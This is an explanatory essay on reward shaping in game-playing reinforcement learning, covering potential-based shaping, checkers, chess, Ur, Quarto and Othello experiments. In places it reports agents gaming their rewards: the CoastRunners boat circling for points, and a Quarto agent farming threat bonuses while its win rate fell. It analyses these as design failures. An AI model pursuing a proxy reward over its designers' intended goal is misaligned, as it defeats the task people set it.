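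Klassen adds that the result applies to every policy, not only the best one. From any position s, every policy's shaped return is its original return minus Φ(s), so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the shaped reward is an unhackable proxy because it ranks all policies as the true reward does.

The 1999 paper also has a converse, which is that only a potential-based extra reward is safe for every set of rules and every original reward. If an extra reward can't be written as a difference in potentials, adding it makes a wrong policy optimal in some task, though not necessarily in every task. Suppose a game has a single decision, where move A earns 1 and move B earns 0, and a bonus of 0.1 is added for A. The bonus isn't potential-based, because it changes the two returns by different amounts, but A was already the better move. If A instead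 earns 0 and B earns 0.05, the same bonus makes A look better even though B is the right move.

For the most part, knowing the rules of the game doesn't make more bonuses safe. Jenner and colleagues proved that, for discounted tasks without an end, the converse still holds when the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible. They assume that if a position can lead to two different next positions, different actions can lead to each of them. Their result still requires the bonus to be safe for every original reward.

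*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that any non-trivial environment with a fixed reward has safe bonuses that aren't potential-based. So the converse alone doesn't show that a capture bonus is unsafe in chess. The case against the bonus rests on adding up the rewards in particular wins and losses.

Potential-based shaping wouldn't have stopped the boat from circling, because it preserves whatever policy was best for the original reward. If that reward is the CoastRunners score, circling in the lagoon beats finishing the course with or without shaping. A designer would first have to replace the score with a reward for finishing the race, and could then add a potential based on progress around the course.

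### Material balance as a potential

In chess, the obvious potential is c times the material balance, where c is again the bonus per point. The balance is zero at the start. Without discounting, an agent that takes 30 points and loses 10 has received 30c − 10c = 20c in extra reward. If it is then checkmated, the game ends and the potential drops from 20c to zero, so the last extra reward is −20c. The extra rewards sum to zero, and the return is −1, the same as for a loss without shaping.

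That last shaping reward is easy to leave out. The theorem treats "game over" as a single final state, so every finished game has the same potential, whether it ended in a win with only a king and pawn or a loss with two extra queens. But the pieces are still on the board after checkmate, so a program that computes the potential from the board will get the same 20 points as before and give no shaping reward.

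The table shows three games at c = 0.1.

| Game | Final balance | Paid along the way | Last payment | Return with last payment | Return without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win after a queen sacrifice | −9 | −0.9 | +0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Draw | +12 | +1.2 | −1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Loss | +20 | +2.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

Without the final reward adjustment, the win has the lowest total reward of the three. The scheme becomes a bonus for the material balance at the end of the game, so the agent can again increase its reward by giving up the win for material. This loss gives more reward than this win whenever c is above 2/29, or about 0.069.

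Even the plain capture bonus, which ignores the agent's own losses, is close to being potential-based in chess. If the potential is c times the material the opponent has lost, then, leaving promotion aside, each capture raises it by c times the value of the piece, and nothing lowers it. The bonus therefore already gives the right rewards during the game and lacks only a final step that subtracts the accumulated total when the game ends. This doesn't work in shogi, because captured pieces return to play and the amount an agent has collected can no longer be read from the board.

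Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, give an intuitive reason for the rule. Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but when the game ends, no next step exists to subtract the last of it. They point out that the same applies when a designer cuts off a training game after a fixed number of moves. An agent that is 20 points ahead at the cut-off must have 20c subtracted from its reward there too, or it will learn to win material and then wait for the move limit.

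Without discounting, the final potential can be any number that is the same for every ending, because it adds the same constant to every game. Klassen's bicycle puzzle uses 9 at the goal without causing a problem. With discounting, the final potential has to be zero. A final potential of 1 at γ = 0.99 would add 0.82 to a 20-move game but only 0.37 to a 100-move game, so the agent would have a reason to end games quickly, whether by winning or by losing.

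The discount factor in the formula must also match the one the agent uses in learning, as *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) specifies. Suppose a designer uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to reward an agent that discounts by 0.99 per move. The agent gets 5c for winning a rook on its tenth move and loses 5c when it is checkmated on its fiftieth. Discounting reduces the reward to 0.91 of its value and the penalty to 0.61, so the agent gains about 1.5c from a lost game and would gain more by delaying the checkmate. The correct formula prevents this by subtracting 0.05c for every move on which the agent holds the extra rook.

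### Games with more than one learner

The theorem covers one agent in a fixed environment, but in self-play the opponent is learning too. Lu et al. (2011), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended it to games with several players, including those in which one player's gain isn't another's loss. They proved that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. Devlin and Kudenko also applied potential-based shaping to multi-agent systems in 2011.

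The single-agent reasoning also applies to several players. If all the other players' policies are fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary environment, where the extra rewards again cancel down to −Φ(s₀), so that player's best replies don't change. This is true of each player, so if all the players' policies are best replies to one another without the extra rewards, they still are with them.

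However, the result covers only which equilibria a game has. There can be several, and shaping changes what the players try early on, so it could still affect which equilibrium they reach, or whether they reach one.

### Shaping as a starting guess

Potential-based shaping is closely related to Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge about material into the agent's starting estimates and keep it out of the reward. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives the shaping rewards with one that receives only the original reward but starts with estimates raised by the potential of each position. He proved that the two make the same updates throughout learning.

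The estimates in question are Q-values. Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the return still to come if it makes move a in position s. After each move, a common method, Q-learning, compares the old estimate with what happened and corrects it in proportion to the error. For the learner with shaping, the error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

where r is the original reward and the maximum is over the moves available in the next position. The unshaped learner has estimates that are higher by Φ(s) in position s and by Φ(s′) in position s′, so its error is

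r + γ[max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The two expressions are equal, so the learners correct their estimates by the same amount and the gap between those estimates stays at Φ. The same argument applies at the next move.

They also behave the same way, as long as they choose moves by comparing estimates, because adding Φ(s) to the estimate of every move in a position doesn't change which move has the highest estimate. A learner that used the absolute size of an estimate, for example by resigning whenever its best estimate fell below some level, would behave differently.

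So an agent can't learn more from a material potential than it could from a good first guess about material, and experience can correct either one. In practice, shaping is easier to apply. A designer can fill in the starting numbers in a table of estimates, but a neural network has no such table. Müller and Kudenko note that setting a network's starting estimates can be difficult or undesirable, while adding a number to the reward is simple.

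### The best policy is safe, but learning may not be faster

An agent that would eventually play perfectly under the shaped reward would also do so under the original one, but training time is limited. Müller and Kudenko show how much can go wrong during training, even with the best possible potential. Their agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from corner to corner. They set each square's potential to its true value, the return that perfect play would earn from there. Every best move then has a shaped reward of exactly zero, and every other move has a negative one.

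With starting estimates of 1 or −1, the agent still hadn't learned the task reliably after 100,000 steps. When the estimates start at 1, every move turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to try every move in every situation. When they start at −1, a bad move with a small penalty looks better than the moves the agent hasn't tried, so it keeps repeating the bad move. With starting estimates of zero, the agent learned quickly but took many more steps to settle down. Estimates slightly below zero worked better still.

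Their remedy is to add a constant, chosen to match the starting estimates, to the potential of every position except the final ones. This doesn't change the designer's preferences between positions. But the final potential has to stay at zero, so the constant produces a large reward or penalty on the last move, and the agent may rush towards any ending it has learned to reach or avoid endings altogether. They warn that this makes the method less suitable where the difference between endings matters, as it does in chess.

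The size of the potential also matters. For a task with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and starting estimates of zero, Müller and Kudenko derive that the potential should stay between 0 and 1. Otherwise the last step gives the wrong signal. In chess at c = 0.1, an agent that is 20 points ahead has a potential of 2. Checkmate then earns it 1 for the win and −2 as the potential drops to zero, for a total of −1. An untrained agent with starting estimates of zero will then rate checkmate below a quiet move it has not tried. Further experience will correct this, because no line of play from that position can earn more than −1, but until then the agent has an incentive to stall. Keeping c below 1/39 (about 0.026) avoids the problem, again leaving promotion aside. The same limit applies to a bonus on the material balance, but here a larger c only makes training longer.

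Heavy discounting distorts the rewards for captures too. At γ = 0.9, an agent that is already 10 points ahead and wins a pawn receives (0.9 × 11 − 10)c, which is −0.1c. A quiet move would have earned −c, so the capture is still the better choice, but an agent that has tried only the capture sees a penalty. At γ = 0.99 this can't happen in ordinary chess, since the agent would need to be about 100 points ahead.

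Forbes and colleagues report a more serious failure in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must complete a long sequence of actions before scoring anything. Agents usually need an extra reward for exploring, and here they got one for reaching unfamiliar situations. Such a reward depends on the agent's whole history, so it isn't a potential, but there are ways to convert it into a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. The team tested three of these, and none did better than the original exploration reward, which doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

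One of the three methods converts the reward by subtracting all of it on the last step of the game, much like the final adjustment in chess. It doesn't correct for discounting along the way, so the final penalty has to make up for all of it. At a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a reward of 1 from a thousand steps earlier takes a final penalty of about 23,000. Forbes and colleagues don't single this out as the cause, but they conclude that the existing methods are unsuitable for long games that need a lot of exploration. Their own method changes the exploration reward only when that reward would alter which action looks best, and it performed better than the unconverted reward. But it relies on the agent's own estimates to determine this, and those may be poor early in training.

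The guarantee can also fail if the potential changes during training. Designers might well want a changing potential, because they can often say which moves they like but not what every position is worth. Harutyunyan and colleagues had proposed learning a potential from such advice while the agent trains, and claimed that the best policy would be unaffected as long as the potential started at zero. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), including Harutyunyan, showed that this claim is wrong. The extra rewards cancel except for the potential at the moment the agent chooses an action. That potential is no longer zero, and in this method it differs between actions, so it can change which action ranks highest. They found a correction that restores the guarantee, but with it even good advice no longer sped up learning.

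They then suggested a simpler method, in which the advice influences the agent's choices at first and that influence is reduced to zero before training ends. This resembles a capture bonus that shrinks to nothing. The method worked in their own experiments with both good and misleading advice, but it was one of the three methods that didn't help in Montezuma's Revenge.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews twelve families of methods and stresses that the classical guarantee is for a fixed potential. He discusses replay buffers and reward normalization as features of modern training systems that can interfere with this guarantee. A replay buffer stores old moves and their rewards so the agent can learn from them again. If a designer halves c from 0.1 to 0.05 during training, the buffer may still hold a queen capture that earned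 0.9, while the last shaping reward in a new game subtracts only 0.45.

Normalization rescales rewards to a convenient size, and some systems also clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1. In the lost game in the table, at c = 0.1, no capture is worth more than 0.9, so clipping doesn't change these rewards, and they still add up to 2.0 after subtracting the agent's own losses. The last move should earn −3, made up of −1 for the defeat and −2 for the material. Clipping changes this to −1, so the agent earns a total of 1.0 for losing, just as it did when the designer forgot the final material deduction.

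## Checkers and chess: material as a reward and as an estimate

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes an IBM 704 program that improved at checkers by playing it. The program received no reward for winning. Instead, Samuel gave it a count of the pieces on each side and didn't let it change the weight of that count.

### A program that counted pieces

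The program looked at least a few moves ahead and scored each position it could reach. It assumed that the opponent would aim for low scores and chose its own move accordingly. The score was a weighted sum. One term measured the piece advantage, with two kings worth as much as three ordinary pieces. Samuel also adjusted this term so the program would favour trades when ahead and avoid them when behind. Sixteen other terms, drawn from a list of 38, described features such as control of the centre, and the program learned their weights.

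Samuel fixed the piece term because he thought it helped define the task. He wrote that if he had reversed its sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, and learning would only have made it better at giving pieces away.

The program learned the other weights by comparing the score it had given a position with the score its look-ahead produced one move later. If the later score was higher, the program had underrated the earlier position, so it gave more weight to the terms that had counted in its favour. Samuel wanted a position's score to match the scores of the positions that would follow. He reasoned that if they matched perfectly, scoring a position would be as good as looking ahead to the end of the game.

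In a footnote, Samuel pointed out a flaw in this argument. A program could score every position by counting the squares on the board. That number never changes, so early and late scores would always agree, but they would not measure how good a position is. He thought the compulsory piece term ruled this out.

Sutton and Barto show that fixing the weight of the piece advantage doesn't keep the scores meaningful, because the learned terms can cancel the fixed one. Suppose the piece advantage has a weight of 1, and one of the learned terms usually equals half the piece advantage. If the program gives that term a weight of −2, the two add up to about zero whatever happens on the board. The scores are then consistent from move to move, but they no longer distinguish a won position from a lost one. A reward for the result would expose the problem, because a score of zero just before a win would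 not match the +1 that followed.

So the program could get worse with practice, and Sutton and Barto write that Samuel saw this happen in long sessions of self-play. He fixed it by setting the largest learned weight to zero. In the 1959 paper, the program does this automatically. One copy, Alpha, learned during each game, while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta copied its weights. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. Game results therefore did affect learning, but the program used them only to evaluate a whole set of weights.

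Samuel believed that Alpha sometimes got stuck at a local optimum and that the rule helped it escape. Sutton and Barto suggest that the rule may instead have moved the program away from scores that were consistent but had little to do with winning. The published games don't settle the question. In the first 28, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, including five of the last seven. At least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two of them held it again later with the opposite sign. Samuel then made several changes, such as learning less from the opponent's mistakes and introducing new terms less often. In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, drew six and lost four. He warned that the two series weren't strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights during part of the second.

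The improvement suggests that erratic updates caused at least part of the trouble. In *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, a draft epilogue from 1980, Samuel wrote that the method learned quickly but soon reached a plateau. He blamed the lack of instruction from experts about how they thought and didn't mention the missing reward.

None of this shows the program giving up wins for pieces, which would be hard to do in checkers. A player loses by being unable to move, and Samuel notes that nearly all games end with one side losing all its pieces. A program that maximizes its piece advantage is therefore pursuing the usual way of winning. In chess, a player can give checkmate while the opponent still has most of their pieces, so pursuing material can conflict with winning much more easily.

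Samuel did run into stalling in another version of the program, which stored positions together with their scores. Two kings against one was nearly always a winning position, and every sensible move led to another position with a winning score, so the scores gave the program no basis for choosing the move that made progress. He fixed this by shrinking the score slightly for each move of look-ahead, which works like a discount factor. He reports that several of his early attempts at learning failed because they lacked this "sense of direction". After 28 games, the version that learned weights still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner.

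### What a lost game can correct

Samuel's fixed weight on material acts like a reward in that lost games can't change it. Sutton and Barto advise designers to put their knowledge of material into the starting estimate, which lost games can change.

A chess agent that gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss might start with a guess that being a rook ahead is worth 0.5. In one kind of position, it can take a rook offered as bait, but it always loses afterwards. If each loss moves its estimate for the position after the capture a tenth of the way towards −1, the estimate falls to −0.82 after 20 games. A quiet move that wins one game in five and loses the rest has an expected result of −0.6, so the agent now prefers it.

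Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.1 for each point of material it captures. Taking the rook then returns 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 in each of those 20 games. An agent that has learned this value exactly will still take the rook, because −0.5 is better than −0.6, and further games would not change its choice.

However, play doesn't always correct an estimate. An agent that overrates a position will steer towards it and get results that lower the estimate. But if it underrates a queen sacrifice, it may never play one, and so never get the results that would raise the estimate. Estimating positions by material can therefore leave an agent too cautious about giving up pieces.

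### Learning what the pieces are worth

In 1997, Beal and Smith published a method for a chess program to learn piece values from the outcomes of its own games. *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains* (Smith, 2000) describes these experiments in detail. Every piece, from pawn to queen, started with a value of 1. In each run, the program played 10,000 games against itself, looking four plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side) and choosing at random between moves that led to equal material.

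The program added up the values of its own pieces, subtracted the opponent's, and converted the difference v into a predicted probability of winning:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

In one run, a pawn ended up with a value of 0.60. A two-pawn lead therefore gave v = 1.2 and a predicted probability of 0.77. After each game, the program changed the piece values to bring each prediction closer to the later ones and to the final result.

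The reason this works is easiest to see in a simpler version that compares every prediction directly with the result. When the program is two pawns ahead, its prediction of 0.77 is 0.23 too low if it wins and 0.77 too high if it loses. These errors cancel out when the side with two extra pawns wins 77% of the time, and the value of a pawn then stops changing.

The learned values look familiar. The table shows averages over five runs at two search depths, scaled so that a pawn is worth 1.

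| Piece | Textbook value | Learned, three plies | Learned, four plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Knight | 3 | 1.75 | 2.72 |
| Bishop | 3 | 2.31 | 3.38 |
| Rook | 5 | 3.88 | 4.97 |
| Queen | 9 | 8.08 | 11.49 |

Smith then played matches of 2,000 games between two programs that were identical except that one used learned values and the other used the textbook ones. The values from each of the five four-ply runs scored 58% or 59%, and learned values scored between 54% and 63% across search depths from one to six plies. However, he stopped games after 200 moves by each side and gave the win to the side with more material if both programs agreed on which side that was, so some of those wins may have gone to a side that couldn't have given checkmate.

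The values also depend on how strong the players are. When both sides chose moves entirely at random, 10,000 games produced no useful piece values, and with very shallow searches learning was slow and erratic. Smith looked at some of the games and concluded that the players were too weak to turn an advantage into a win reliably. An extra rook is worth less to players that weak, but a capture reward based on the textbook values would still give them the full 5 points for taking one.

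The same method also worked in shogi, where a program rewarded for captures could collect the reward repeatedly for the same piece. Using material as an estimate avoids this problem because the program counts only the pieces each side has now, not past captures.

The S-shaped curve limits how much material can affect the prediction. With the values from the same run, gaining a pawn in a level position raises the predicted chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. For a side that is already a queen ahead, another pawn adds only 0.06 percentage points. No amount of material can bring the prediction above 1, the value of an actual win.

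That limit changes the program's moves less than one might expect. The curve always rises, so the program still ranks an unfinished position with an extra pawn above one without it. If its search finds no checkmate, it will take the pawn, as an agent with a capture reward would. Over a few moves, the two could be hard to tell apart.

### KnightCap

A program that starts with only piece values can play decently and then learn much more from the results of its games. In *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000) showed this with a program called KnightCap. They initially set a pawn's value to 1, a knight's or bishop's to 4, a rook's to 6 and a queen's to 12, and set the weights of KnightCap's many positional features to zero.

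They then connected it to the Free Internet Chess Server, where it played humans and other programs. Over 25 games without learning, it earned a rating of about 1650, roughly that of a class B club player. It made no short-term tactical errors but, in their words, was "positionally completely ignorant".

KnightCap reached a rating of 2150, comparable with human masters, within three days and 308 games of starting to learn. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 500 points lower has an expected score of about 5% against it. KnightCap learned only from game results, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. As in Smith's experiments, a curve kept its estimates between −1 and 1. At the start, being a pawn ahead counted as 0.25, so being a rook ahead counted as about 0.91 and being a queen ahead as just under 1.

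The 500-point rise didn't come mainly from correcting the piece values. Baxter and colleagues kept the pawn's value fixed in this experiment, and when they let it vary in another, it fell by less than 7% over 1,764 games. They attribute the speed of the improvement partly to the positional weights. Because these all started at zero, even small changes to them altered how KnightCap chose between positions with equal material. It learned, for example, a bonus for castling, which the piece values alone didn't account for.

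An opponent's mistakes could distort KnightCap's learning, as they could with Samuel's program. If the opponent blunders away a rook, the program's estimate jumps, and the learning rule then raises the estimate for the previous position. A program trained this way would learn to expect blunders. Baxter and colleagues therefore ignored any rise in the estimate unless KnightCap had predicted the opponent's move.

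In a later copy of the paper, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2001) test how much the starting values mattered by setting every weight equal to the value of a pawn. In the best of three attempts, KnightCap's rating rose only from about 1250 to about 1550 in more than 1,000 games. That was still below the starting rating of the version with sensible piece values.

This also made every positional feature count as much as a pawn, so it wasn't a clean test of knowledge about material. The program had to unlearn those positional weights as well as learn that queens are valuable. But the result fits the researchers' view that starting close to good weights is important for fast learning.

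A version of KnightCap trained by self-play for 600 games, starting from the good piece values, scored only 11% in a 100-game match against the version that had learned online. Chess has no dice to vary the games, and KnightCap tended to play similar games against itself. Smith's program avoided this by choosing randomly between equal moves, although he didn't test it against online opponents. Good piece values and a reward for the result were not enough for KnightCap, which also needed opponents who exposed its mistakes.

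### A chess agent trained on material

In *TDDE19*, a student project at Linköping University, Lothian, Nagy and colleagues (2022) compared material and results more directly. They trained two versions of a chess agent modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program. Each version had a neural network that suggested moves and estimated the value of positions, and a search that used these estimates to choose a move.

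One version learned to predict the result, so it labelled every position in a game with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss or 0 for a draw. The other labelled each unfinished position with the current material difference, using the usual piece values of 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9 and scaling the total. Material replaced the result in these positions instead of adding to it, although the students describe this as reward shaping. A position's label therefore stayed the same no matter how many games the agent lost from it.

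Both versions lost every game against Stockfish, a strong chess program, even at its lowest setting, rated 1350. To compare them, one of the students, rated about 800 on an online chess site, played three games against each. The material version won all three, and the version trained on results lost all three.

If the version made no difference, there would be a one in 20 chance that the material version got all three wins. But there was only one opponent, and each version was trained only once, so this is weak evidence about the methods in general. The students report that the result version often seemed to move at random and overlooked free pieces. In one game it was checkmated on move 13.

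The students found the material version good at punishing blunders but "bad at finding checkmates and finishing games". They say that it took material even when this had bad long-term consequences, but they don't report how often. The labels probably explain the weak finishing, because two positions with the same material get the same label even if only one is two moves from checkmate. The network therefore can't learn from these labels which position is nearer to a win, and the agent has to find the mate through search.

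In the first of the three winning games, the agent captured all the opponent's pieces except the king and one pawn, then gave checkmate five moves later. In the second, it captured the opponent's last pawn on move 65 and gave checkmate on move 68. In the third, the checkmating move also captured the last pawn.

The third game also contains a long stretch in which little happened. After 18 moves the agent was 12 points ahead, then spent seven of its next nine moves shuttling a bishop between three squares. Later it had a rook and several pawns against a king and a single pawn, but needed 19 more moves to win, during which it promoted two pawns to queens.

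This resembles the stalling that a material reward should encourage, but it may instead be the result of too little training. The second game supports insufficient training as the explanation. According to the computer analysis printed with it, the agent could have captured an undefended queen on move 31 but didn't, and an agent well trained to collect material would have taken it.

The clearest result is that material labels helped a weak agent beat a weak player. The agent won the games in which it collected so much material. Lothian and colleagues don't compare capture totals between the two versions, so their experiment can't show that one captured more and won less. They also didn't train a version that switched from material labels to game results, which would have tested whether an agent could keep the early advantage without being weak at finishing games.

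### Learning from results alone

An agent can learn a complex game without material rewards if it can play enough games. An early example is TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program. Sutton and Barto explain that its reward was zero on every step except when it won, so it received nothing for "hitting" an opposing piece, which sends that piece back to the start. A bonus for hits would have been repeatable, since the piece re-enters the board and can be hit again.

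TD-Gammon started with random weights, and its first games against itself could last hundreds or thousands of moves before one side won almost by accident. Its play improved rapidly after a few dozen games. After about 300,000 games, the first version played roughly as well as the best earlier programs, which relied on extensive knowledge of backgammon. The program eventually played almost as well as the world's strongest players.

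Backgammon is a favourable case because even clumsy play eventually produces a winner, whereas random chess games mostly end without a checkmate. The dice also expose the program to a variety of positions. Baxter and colleagues listed the dice among the reasons TD-Gammon had worked, and in 2000 they called it disappointing that nobody had repeated its success in chess, Go or Othello.

AlphaZero later learned chess through self-play, using the result of each game as its training signal. Lothian and colleagues report that it played 44 million games in nine hours on more than 5,000 of Google's specialized processors. Their own agents played about 100,000 games in 48 hours on 16 graphics processors. AlphaZero therefore had about 440 times as many games to learn which moves led to wins.

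This makes the failure of the result-trained version much less surprising. It used the same kind of training signal as AlphaZero but had far too few games to learn from. The material version could learn something useful from every position, even in a game where both sides played badly, so it learned more from a small number of games. With 44 million games, the material version would presumably stop leaving queens uncaptured, but its labels still wouldn't show which of two positions with equal material was closer to checkmate.

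## The Royal Game of Ur and Othello

In chess, an agent can earn only a limited number of capture bonuses because captured pieces don't return to play. The Royal Game of Ur has no such limit, since a captured piece starts its journey again and can be captured again. In Othello, the pieces never leave the board, but they can change sides many times, so an agent can earn a bonus for the same piece more than once.

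### Captures that can be repeated

Getty's *Royal Game of Ur*, a museum handout, reproduces a 4,600-year-old board from Mesopotamia and gives simple modern rules that Irving Finkel worked out from a later cuneiform tablet. Two players race seven pieces each along a track. Each piece crosses four private squares, then a middle row of eight shared squares, then two more private squares. Players throw four dice, each counting 0 or 1, and move a piece by the total. A piece that lands on an opposing piece in the shared row sends it back to the start, except on one safe square. The first player to get every piece off the board wins.

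Malhotra and Malik (2022), in *Solving Royal Game of Ur Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a smaller version with four pieces a side and two dice. They used these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | +100 |
| Losing the game | 0 |
| Capturing a piece | +10 |
| Landing on the safe square in the shared row | +20 |
| Any other step in the shared row | −1 |

Ten captures earn as much as a win, and so do five landings on the safe square. The small penalties change this only slightly, since a piece that crosses the shared row one square at a time loses 7 points. Four pieces that each land on the safe square once earn 80 points. To earn more there, the agent needs one of its pieces to be captured, which carries no penalty and lets the piece land on the square again for another 20 points.

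This makes both bonuses repeatable, and in self-play two agents can both gain by repeatedly capturing each other's pieces. The rules limit stalling somewhat because a player must move whenever a legal move exists. An agent therefore can't leave its pieces waiting to make captures, and they will all reach the end unless the opponent keeps sending them back.

Discounting could make captures count for far more relative to winning. Malhotra and Malik give 0.9 as a typical discount factor but don't say whether they used it. Two dice move a piece one square per turn on average, and four pieces need about 15 squares each, so a win is roughly 60 turns away at the start. With a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, the 100 points for winning are worth about 0.18 at that stage, less than a fiftieth of the value of an immediate capture.

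They had first tried giving the agent a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The agent needed a very large number of games to learn, and it didn't learn the strategic moves well enough. They attributed this partly to the game itself, in which strategy matters only in a few places. They give no win rate for that agent, so readers can't tell how much the extra rewards improved its play.

The three final agents, each trained with a different learning method for 100,000 games, each played 100 games against an opponent that moved at random. They won 60, 55 and 54 games. A player no better than its opponent would win 60 or more about 3% of the time, and 54 or more about a quarter of the time. Among three such players, at least one would win 60 or more about 8% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence that the agents learned to win.

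Malhotra and Malik don't report how many captures the agents made, so their results don't show that the agents gave up wins for captures. Games became shorter during training, which is weak evidence against stalling. Malhotra and Malik also describe a position in which the agent must choose between a capture and the safe square. The reward is 20 for the safe square and 10 for the capture, so the agent's choice there would be little evidence of which move wins more often.

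### Threats in Quarto

A student project on Quarto, a game with no captures, includes the comparison missing for Ur. Players place 16 different pieces on a 4-by-4 board and try to complete a line of four that share an attribute, such as height or colour. The opponent chooses which piece a player must place.

The students gave the agent a reward of 10 for a win and −10 for a loss. In their first design, the agent also earned 6 for creating a threat to complete a line and 7 for blocking one. Creating four threats therefore earned 24, more than the 20-point difference between winning and losing. During training, the win rate peaked at about 75% and then fell, while the total reward and the number of threats kept rising. In the games they examined, the agent created and blocked threats when it could have won more directly. One would expect the same pattern from a bad capture bonus, with captures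 in place of threats, but this result comes from a single training run.

They then cut both threat rewards to 2 and added a penalty for long games. The new agent won 78.6% of its games against a random opponent, compared with 50.3% for one trained only on results. After self-play training, the figures were 98.6% and 27.7%.

Those gaps probably overstate the benefit of extra rewards in general, because the students chose the final reward values by their effect on the win rate. The threat bonuses may also have contributed little, since the best agent created only 0.19 threats per game, while the self-play agent trained on results created 1.25. The two agents differed more in how often they handed the opponent a piece that won on the next move. The best agent did so 0.03 times per game and the self-play agent 1.40 times. The penalty for that mistake was 10, the same as for a loss, and the mistake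 is much more closely tied to losing than a threat is to winning. In another experiment, where agents learned from a fixed collection of recorded games instead of playing their own, the extra rewards made hardly any difference.

### Why many discs can mean a lost game

Othello uses discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player places a disc so that it traps one or more opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, then flips the trapped discs. A player who can't flip anything passes. When neither player can move, whoever has more discs wins.

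If an Othello agent gets a bonus for every disc it flips and no deduction for discs it loses, it can earn the bonus repeatedly from the same disc as it flips back and forth. Rewarding the change in disc difference works better. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the final margin, which is positive exactly when the agent has won, unlike the material balance in chess.

Before the end, however, the player with more discs is often in the worse position. Rose (2005), a former world champion, explains why with a short sequence of moves in the strategy guide *Othello*. White, a beginner who likes to flip as many discs as possible, plays a3 and flips seven, which, with the new disc, shifts the disc difference by 15 in White's favour. Black replies a2, and White's only legal move is now b2, diagonally next to the corner at a1. Black can then take that corner. A few moves later Black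 plays a7, and White again has only one legal move, b7, which exposes the corner at a8.

Corners matter in Othello because a disc there can never be flipped. No square lies beyond the corner, so the opponent can't trap the disc between two of their own. Discs connected to a corner can also become permanent. A corner taken early is usually worth more because the player has more time to build on it.

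White lost the corner because it had run out of other moves. Each move has to trap an opposing disc, so a player who has flipped most of the board has few discs left to trap. The player's own discs beside empty squares, called frontier discs, also give the opponent plenty of moves. Players call the number of available moves mobility. An agent rewarded c per point of disc difference would get 15c immediately for a3, and would have to learn from later losses that the move led to the loss of two corners. Rose is describing human beginners, so the example illustrates the danger but doesn't show that a trained agent made this mistake.

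### Disc difference in AlphaZero's search

Boeckx and Neyt (2026), in *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*, used disc difference as one of seven parts of a potential for Othello. The others were:

- the number of legal moves available
- empty squares next to opposing discs, which may offer moves later
- corners held
- a penalty for discs close to empty corners
- a penalty for frontier discs
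- secure edges connected to corners

The potential Φ is a weighted sum of all seven parts, so several of the others count against the kind of move White made at a3.

AlphaZero chooses a move by simulating many continuations. When a simulation reaches a new position, the neural network estimates its value v, and the search averages such estimates to decide which moves deserve more attention. Boeckx and Neyt changed the estimate to

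v′ = v + 0.15 × [γΦ(new position) − Φ(previous position)]

where γ is normally 1. Suppose the network rates two new positions at 0.10 and 0.05, and the potential is unchanged in the first but rises by 0.5 in the second. The adjusted values are 0.10 and 0.125, so the search now favours the second.

The method changed the search values but not the reward. The network still learned to predict the final result, so defeats could correct its estimates. But a bad potential could do damage, because the network also learned to imitate the moves that the search preferred. The theorem on potentials doesn't rule this out, because the method adds the latest change in potential to an estimate of the unshaped result and never subtracts that change.

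The other method left the search unchanged and gave the network an extra output trained to predict Φ. The weight on this prediction's error fell from 1 to 0.1 over 20 rounds of training. The network's outputs share internal layers, so learning to predict corners and mobility might help it judge positions. Training rewards the agent for predicting Φ accurately, not for reaching positions where Φ is high.

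Boeckx and Neyt compared ordinary AlphaZero with versions that used each method alone and both together. They counted how many rounds of training each version needed to win 75% of its games against Edax, a strong Othello program, at level 30, which they describe as superhuman. Every version played these test games without shaping.

Shaping the search alone did slightly worse than no shaping. The extra output alone helped slightly, but not in every setting. Only the two together consistently beat ordinary AlphaZero, and their advantage shrank with more simulations per move. Boeckx and Neyt think a deeper search finds good strategies without help.

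The researchers call this an initial assessment, and they didn't test disc difference separately from the other six parts. Disc difference may have helped, or it may have done harm that the other parts made up for. The experiment didn't change the result that the network learns from, which the researchers leave to future work, so it can't show what would happen if the agent were rewarded for discs.

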